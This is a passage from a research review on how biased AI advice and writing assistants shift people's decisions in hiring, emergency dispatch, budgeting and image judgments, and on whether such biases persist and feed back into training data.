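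A larger group of professionals didn't resist biased advice either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 people in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. They would have made some of these choices anyway, so the rate doesn't show how many decisions the AI changed. But people who could recognise discrimination should have followed the biased system less often. In its own account of the study, the Commission team concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

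### Police or medical help

An earlier experiment suggested that a change of wording could reduce the harm. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

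A control group decided without AI, while the other participants received advice from a version of GPT-2. To induce a bias, the researchers trained one version on 2,000 short examples. It then recommended calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The researchers phrased its output as an instruction for some participants ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and as a description for others ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

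The researchers report odds ratios, where 1 means that race or religion made no difference to the decision. If people called the police for 40 of every 100 white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called for about 51 of every 100 Black men.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black rather than white man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
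| Clinicians: Muslim man rather than religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Other participants: Black rather than white man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Other participants: Muslim man rather than religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions are statistically significant. Without AI, clinicians and other participants treated the men about equally. Biased instructions led both groups to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men, but biased descriptions did not.

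However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the two groups differ. A rough comparison based on the published confidence intervals shows a clear difference between the two wordings for Muslim men, but the difference for Black men could be due to chance. There is better evidence on whether people followed the model. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of calling them by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among other participants, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect.

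The flags may have limited the biased model's harm because they were easy to ignore. Non-clinicians didn't significantly follow the unbiased model's flags either, so they also lost the help that model could have given. Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags (odds ratio 1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians disregarded the biased model because it called for police involvement unreasonably often. If so, the clinicians used the flags as intended, weighing them against what they had read.

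The two conditions differed in how often people saw a message, as well as in its wording. When the model favoured medical help, people in the instruction condition were told to send it, while those in the description condition saw no flag. People who read advice on every call may come to rely on it more than people who see only an occasional warning. An experiment that showed a message on every call in both conditions, using descriptions such as "our model has found no risk of violence", would separate the effect of wording from that of frequency.

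The control group's fairness is also uncertain. The call summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants more cautious. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or a voice might have revealed biases that their experiment missed.

Participants saw only a fixed sentence, so the finding is about how people treat advice and depends little on the fact that GPT-2 is older and far weaker than today's models.

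### A mayor's budget

A model has more opportunity to influence a decision in a conversation than in a single sentence of advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, played the mayor of a city. They divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, asked a chatbot for feedback, discussed the plan with it and then made a final allocation. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, and hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral, so the bias being tested came from those instructions rather than its training data.

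Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's politics even when those politics conflicted with their own. The table shows the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Area | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
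| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

After an average of only about five messages, both groups moved about 8% of the total budget from areas their own party tends to favour to areas the other party tends to favour.

These figures compare each person's budget before and after the conversation, so they include any change that a neutral chatbot would also have caused. When Fisher and colleagues compared the biased chatbots with the neutral one, the shifts in education remained significant for both groups, as did the Democrats' shift on veterans and the Republicans' on public safety. The other four shifts were not significant at the usual 5% level, although the two on welfare came close.

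People who submit a plan for feedback are inviting changes, and 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the allocation. The city was imaginary, so accepting the chatbot's suggestions had no consequences for them. A real mayor would have to consider constituents, colleagues and last year's budget. The experiment is still a useful model of a common use of writing tools, in which someone drafts a proposal and asks an assistant to improve it.

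The researchers had GPT-4 label the conversations to find out how the chatbots persuaded people. The biased and neutral versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and repetition, but the conservative version put more emphasis on security and the liberal one on fairness. The slanted assistant in the social media essays seems to have worked similarly, by determining which points the writer thought about.

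In a second task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Their opinions also tended to move in the direction of its bias, though not in every group. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved people in a liberal direction. The neutral chatbot's effect may reflect a learned bias, but balanced information could have had the same effect on people who had never heard of the topic.

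### Automation bias and what reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A dispatcher who sends the police to a calm man on a model's recommendation makes an error of commission, while a care manager who doesn't ask about a woman's chest infection because the summary left it out makes an error of omission.

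Following biased advice doesn't always fit the definition. In the hiring experiment, the résumés were about equally good, so participants who accepted the AI's choice had little evidence against it to disregard.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review suggests that a language model's fluent, confident prose could make this bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

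Professional training helps, at least with mammograms. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation based on written breast-imaging cases, more advanced trainees had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 took part. Clinicians in the hotline experiment were not clearly better than other people at resisting biased instructions, and hiring experience made no detectable difference to choices between résumés. This is likely because training protects people when it lets them check the answer. A radiologist can look at the image again, but medical school doesn't teach clinicians to predict violence from a short call summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

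The evidence that general knowledge of AI reduces its influence is weaker. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on one of the opinion topics. On the budget, knowledge made a marginal difference in one area for each party. The researchers recommend AI education on this basis. However, they didn't randomly assign knowledge, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. With so many comparisons, one or two of these results could also arise by chance.

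Noticing the bias didn't protect people from it. About 54% of those who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but their budgets and opinions shifted about as much as those of users who didn't. In the hiring experiment, even people who called the AI's recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. People may sincerely reject a source and still use it when they have to choose quickly.

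Wilson and colleagues also tested an exercise that some employers use in unconscious-bias training. In an implicit association test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate certain ideas, in this case race and social status. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test before screening résumés can increase the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. This is only a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Taking the test first also seems to have affected which candidates people preferred for high-status and low-status jobs, rather than how closely they followed the AI. The result therefore offers little support for using the test to reduce reliance on biased recommendations.

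*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

Wording the AI's output as a description rather than an instruction had the clearest effect of the remedies tested in these experiments, but its value for writing tools may be limited. The hotline participants could check the flag against the call summary. Gemma's summaries of case notes already describe rather than instruct, and their bias lies in which facts they include. A reader who sees only Gemma's summary has nothing to check it against, however neutrally it is worded.

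### Drafted replies to patients

Researchers have studied AI drafting in real work, including doctors' messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In trials at working clinics, doctors and other staff seldom used the drafts, and nearly always edited the ones they did use before sending them. Writers in the UK study of political paragraphs, who had much less at stake, left most of their AI drafts unchanged.

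Researchers mostly measured how long the replies were, how much time they took and how much clinicians changed the drafts. The largest clinic study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* examined 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to GPT-4's drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their messages were significantly longer. In the examples, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance.

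This is encouraging because it suggests that doctors check the most important part of a draft. However, the study didn't test for bias. It didn't compare drafts for men and women, as Rickman did with case notes, or check whether the drafts changed the medical advice that patients received.

Some of the doctors complained that the drafts focused too much on visits. If a model tends to suggest an appointment and a busy doctor leaves the suggestion in, patients may book visits they don't need. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often replies written with and without drafts recommend a visit.

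## Whether a bias stays with people after the AI is gone

In the experiments on hiring, hotline calls and budgets, people made decisions while they could see an AI's advice or soon after getting it. A biased tool affects only the work people do with it if they return to their own judgment afterwards, but if they have learned its bias, it can also affect what they do alone. Psychologists have tested this mainly with image tasks, because many have a known correct answer, which makes a bias easy to measure.

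### From 53% sad to 61% sad

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an algorithm and then to other people. They first asked 50 participants to judge whether the faces in each array of 12, shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

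The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It labelled 65.3% of new arrays "more sad", so the bias grew from 3 points to 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, its bias was 1 point.

The network amplified the bias because the participants' answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it labelled every array "more sad". An algorithm that finds no other pattern does best by always giving the more common answer. Greedy decoding amplifies a majority view in a corpus in the same way.

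Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias (49.9% "more sad"). For another 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the network's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, also rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

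Human partners had much less effect. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, barely amplifying the bias, and the people who then worked with them didn't become significantly more biased. Glickman and Sharot also misled two other groups about who their partner was.

| Actual partner | What participants were told | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
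|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People deferred about equally often to any partner they believed was an AI. What they learned over time depended both on whether the partner was labeled an AI and on how one-sided its answers were.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

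In both tasks the algorithm was still present and gave its answer after each judgment. The last experiment, with 100 people, came closer to testing whether the bias remains once the AI is gone. It used the popular image generator Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time, a bias the researchers hadn't added. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the AI's pictures, then chose again without them. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

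Participants answered the same question just before and after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long any of these effects last.

People don't always imitate what an AI shows them. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had looked at AI-generated faces gave real job candidates lower ratings than people who had looked at photographs did. The generated faces may have raised viewers' standard for attractiveness.

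### Errors that remain after the AI is switched off

In an earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had removed the AI altogether. They asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. The ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. People working alone seldom made mistakes on these samples.

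A follow-up paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), repeated the test with 243 people and a control group that never received AI help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | Without any AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
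| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The comparison group in the second row did the task alone first and used the AI afterwards. Its error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI gave advice, so doing the task alone first did not protect participants from the AI's errors. In that experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

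People may have kept making the AI's errors because they were slow to start paying attention again, or because they had learned a wrong rule. To help distinguish these explanations, Vicente and Matute added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the first of these experiments, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. Inattention alone should produce errors in both directions, so the difference is evidence that some people had learned a rule and applied it to new cases.

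The 2023 paper describes this influence as long-term, but the unaided phase followed the assisted one within the same short session, and nobody tested participants again the next day. In two of the three experiments, the error rate fell substantially as soon as the AI was gone.

The evidence that warnings help is mixed. In one of the 2026 experiments, a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut the error rate from about 28% to 14% after the AI was switched off. In the next experiment, the rates were 24% for the unwarned group, 15% for the warned group and 6% for the control group. The warned group did not differ significantly from the control group, and the researchers conclude that the warning reduced the lasting bias. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so that experiment can't show whether the warning worked. The warning clearly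 did little while the AI was giving advice.

Another experiment tested different ways of describing the AI's accuracy. While the AI was on, people who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 20% for people who read that 80% were correct and 29% for people who read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. After the AI was switched off, the three groups didn't differ significantly.

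### Advice that strengthened or reversed a stereotype

An AI can increase or reduce a bias that people already have, depending largely on whether its advice supports or opposes that bias. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested both kinds of advice in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that matched their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. Even without advice, participants chose more stereotypically male traits for men and more stereotypically female ones for women.

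Participants then judged new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommendations matched the stereotype, participants' choices became more stereotypical than before. When the researchers swapped the recommendations, so that men received traits associated with women and vice versa, participants' bias reversed. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were highlighted traits. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description around traits the researchers had supplied, and the results were similar. Because the researchers chose the bias, the study doesn't show how GPT-3.5's own recommendations would have shifted participants' choices.

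To measure how much of the bias carried over into participants' choices, Allan and colleagues divided the bias in those choices by the bias in the advice. With highlighted traits, the figure in the larger experiment was 46% for stereotypical advice and 29% for anti-stereotypical advice. They infer that advice that challenges stereotypes is less persuasive. But participants started with a stereotypical bias, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If that starting bias was 8.5% as large as the bias in the advice, both kinds of advice shifted choices by the same amount, 37.5% of the advice's bias. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

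Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5's wording was less constrained and participants followed its advice less. Participants always had the advice on screen, so the study can't show whether the stronger or reversed stereotypes would have lasted without it.

### Little evidence from ordinary work

Most trials of AI assistance aren't designed to detect a lasting effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They define a "skilling effect" as the difference in outcomes between people who lose an algorithm after using it and people who never had it. In the 2026 tissue experiment, the effect for people who received no warning was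 18 percentage points, because their error rate was 24% after losing the AI, compared with 6% for people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the effect in practice by randomly assigning when professionals gain and lose access to a tool.

A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, offers slight evidence that doctors learn from AI. After repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about children's kidneys, a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions, apparently without intending to.

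In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for a wider effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made similar errors on 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. If forecasters were relying on language models, the crowd's predictions should have moved towards the models' after ChatGPT's launch. On 179 questions open before and after the launch, they did move that way, but no more than the eventual outcomes would explain. Where the models' forecast was 10 points above the crowd's, the estimated movement towards the models beyond what outcomes would explain was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

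This is weak evidence that the models had no influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the crowd's later forecast from February 2023, about two months after the launch and before any of the three models existed. Spiro adds that Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to them.

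### The loop between people and models

These results suggest a feedback loop in which biased text trains a model, the model biases people, and their text trains the next model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased decisions already flow back into training data, but doesn't measure the complete loop.

Researchers have shown the first two steps. Adding Chinese state media to a model's training text changed its answers, and slanted autocomplete changed people's attitudes. Whether the model itself amplifies a bias is less certain. The face network exaggerated a bias in noisy answers, but a language model that samples at temperature 1 should roughly reproduce the proportions in its corpus unless post-training changes them.

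No experiment has shown that people who wrote with a biased tool later produce more biased text without it, or that such text makes the next model more biased. Glickman and Sharot tested only one cycle of this feedback loop and didn't train a second network on the answers of people the first had biased.

A model's output can also return to the training data without changing anybody's mind. People often check an AI's suggested labels, and developers then train new systems on the approved ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants corrected such suggestions less often when it took extra effort. AI-written webpages can enter training data directly too, and they were already common in Pew's sample.

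How far the loop could go depends on whether the bias stays with people. Suppose that 10% of each new corpus is AI text written at temperature 0.5, and people write the rest. In the toy example, 60% of the first corpus calls standardised tests fair, and the model does so 81% of the time. If people's views stay the same, 62% of the next corpus calls the tests fair (0.9 × 60 plus 0.1 × 81), and the share stays at about that level in later ones because most of the text still reflects the original opinions.

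If people's own writing also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's output each time and never moves back, the share reaches 64% in the next corpus and 73% in the fifth, and it keeps rising. Real changes of opinion probably lie between these cases, because they tend to fade over weeks but regular use of a biased tool could renew them. The same process could reduce a bias if a model's output were more balanced than its users' own writing.

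### From sorting pictures to writing

The experiments on lasting bias used classifications and images, which differ from co-writing. Participants made the same kind of judgment dozens or hundreds of times, which is a good way to learn a simple rule such as "when unsure, choose sad". Someone who writes an essay on fracking sees only a few suggestions about it, and their next text may be about something else. A default such as calling an unnamed doctor "he" comes up more often, so it may be easier to pick up than an opinion on one issue. But writers put arguments into their own words, which could make them remember a slanted argument longer than a label on a picture.

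The closest writing experiment measured how well people reason, not whether they took on the AI's opinions. In *Borrowed or kept?*, researchers told some participants to adopt an AI's output in a writing task and had others commit to their own position before consulting it. Twenty minutes later, all of them worked without the AI. Those who had adopted the output reasoned worse than people who had never used AI, while those who had started with their own position did not. So a single writing session can affect later unaided work, at least for a short time.

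To test directly whether a bias persists, researchers could give people a slanted writing assistant, a balanced one or none for several weeks, then remove the assistants. Participants would write about old and new topics a day later and again after a month. Researchers could then train otherwise identical models, one on each group's unaided texts, and compare the opinions in the models' output.
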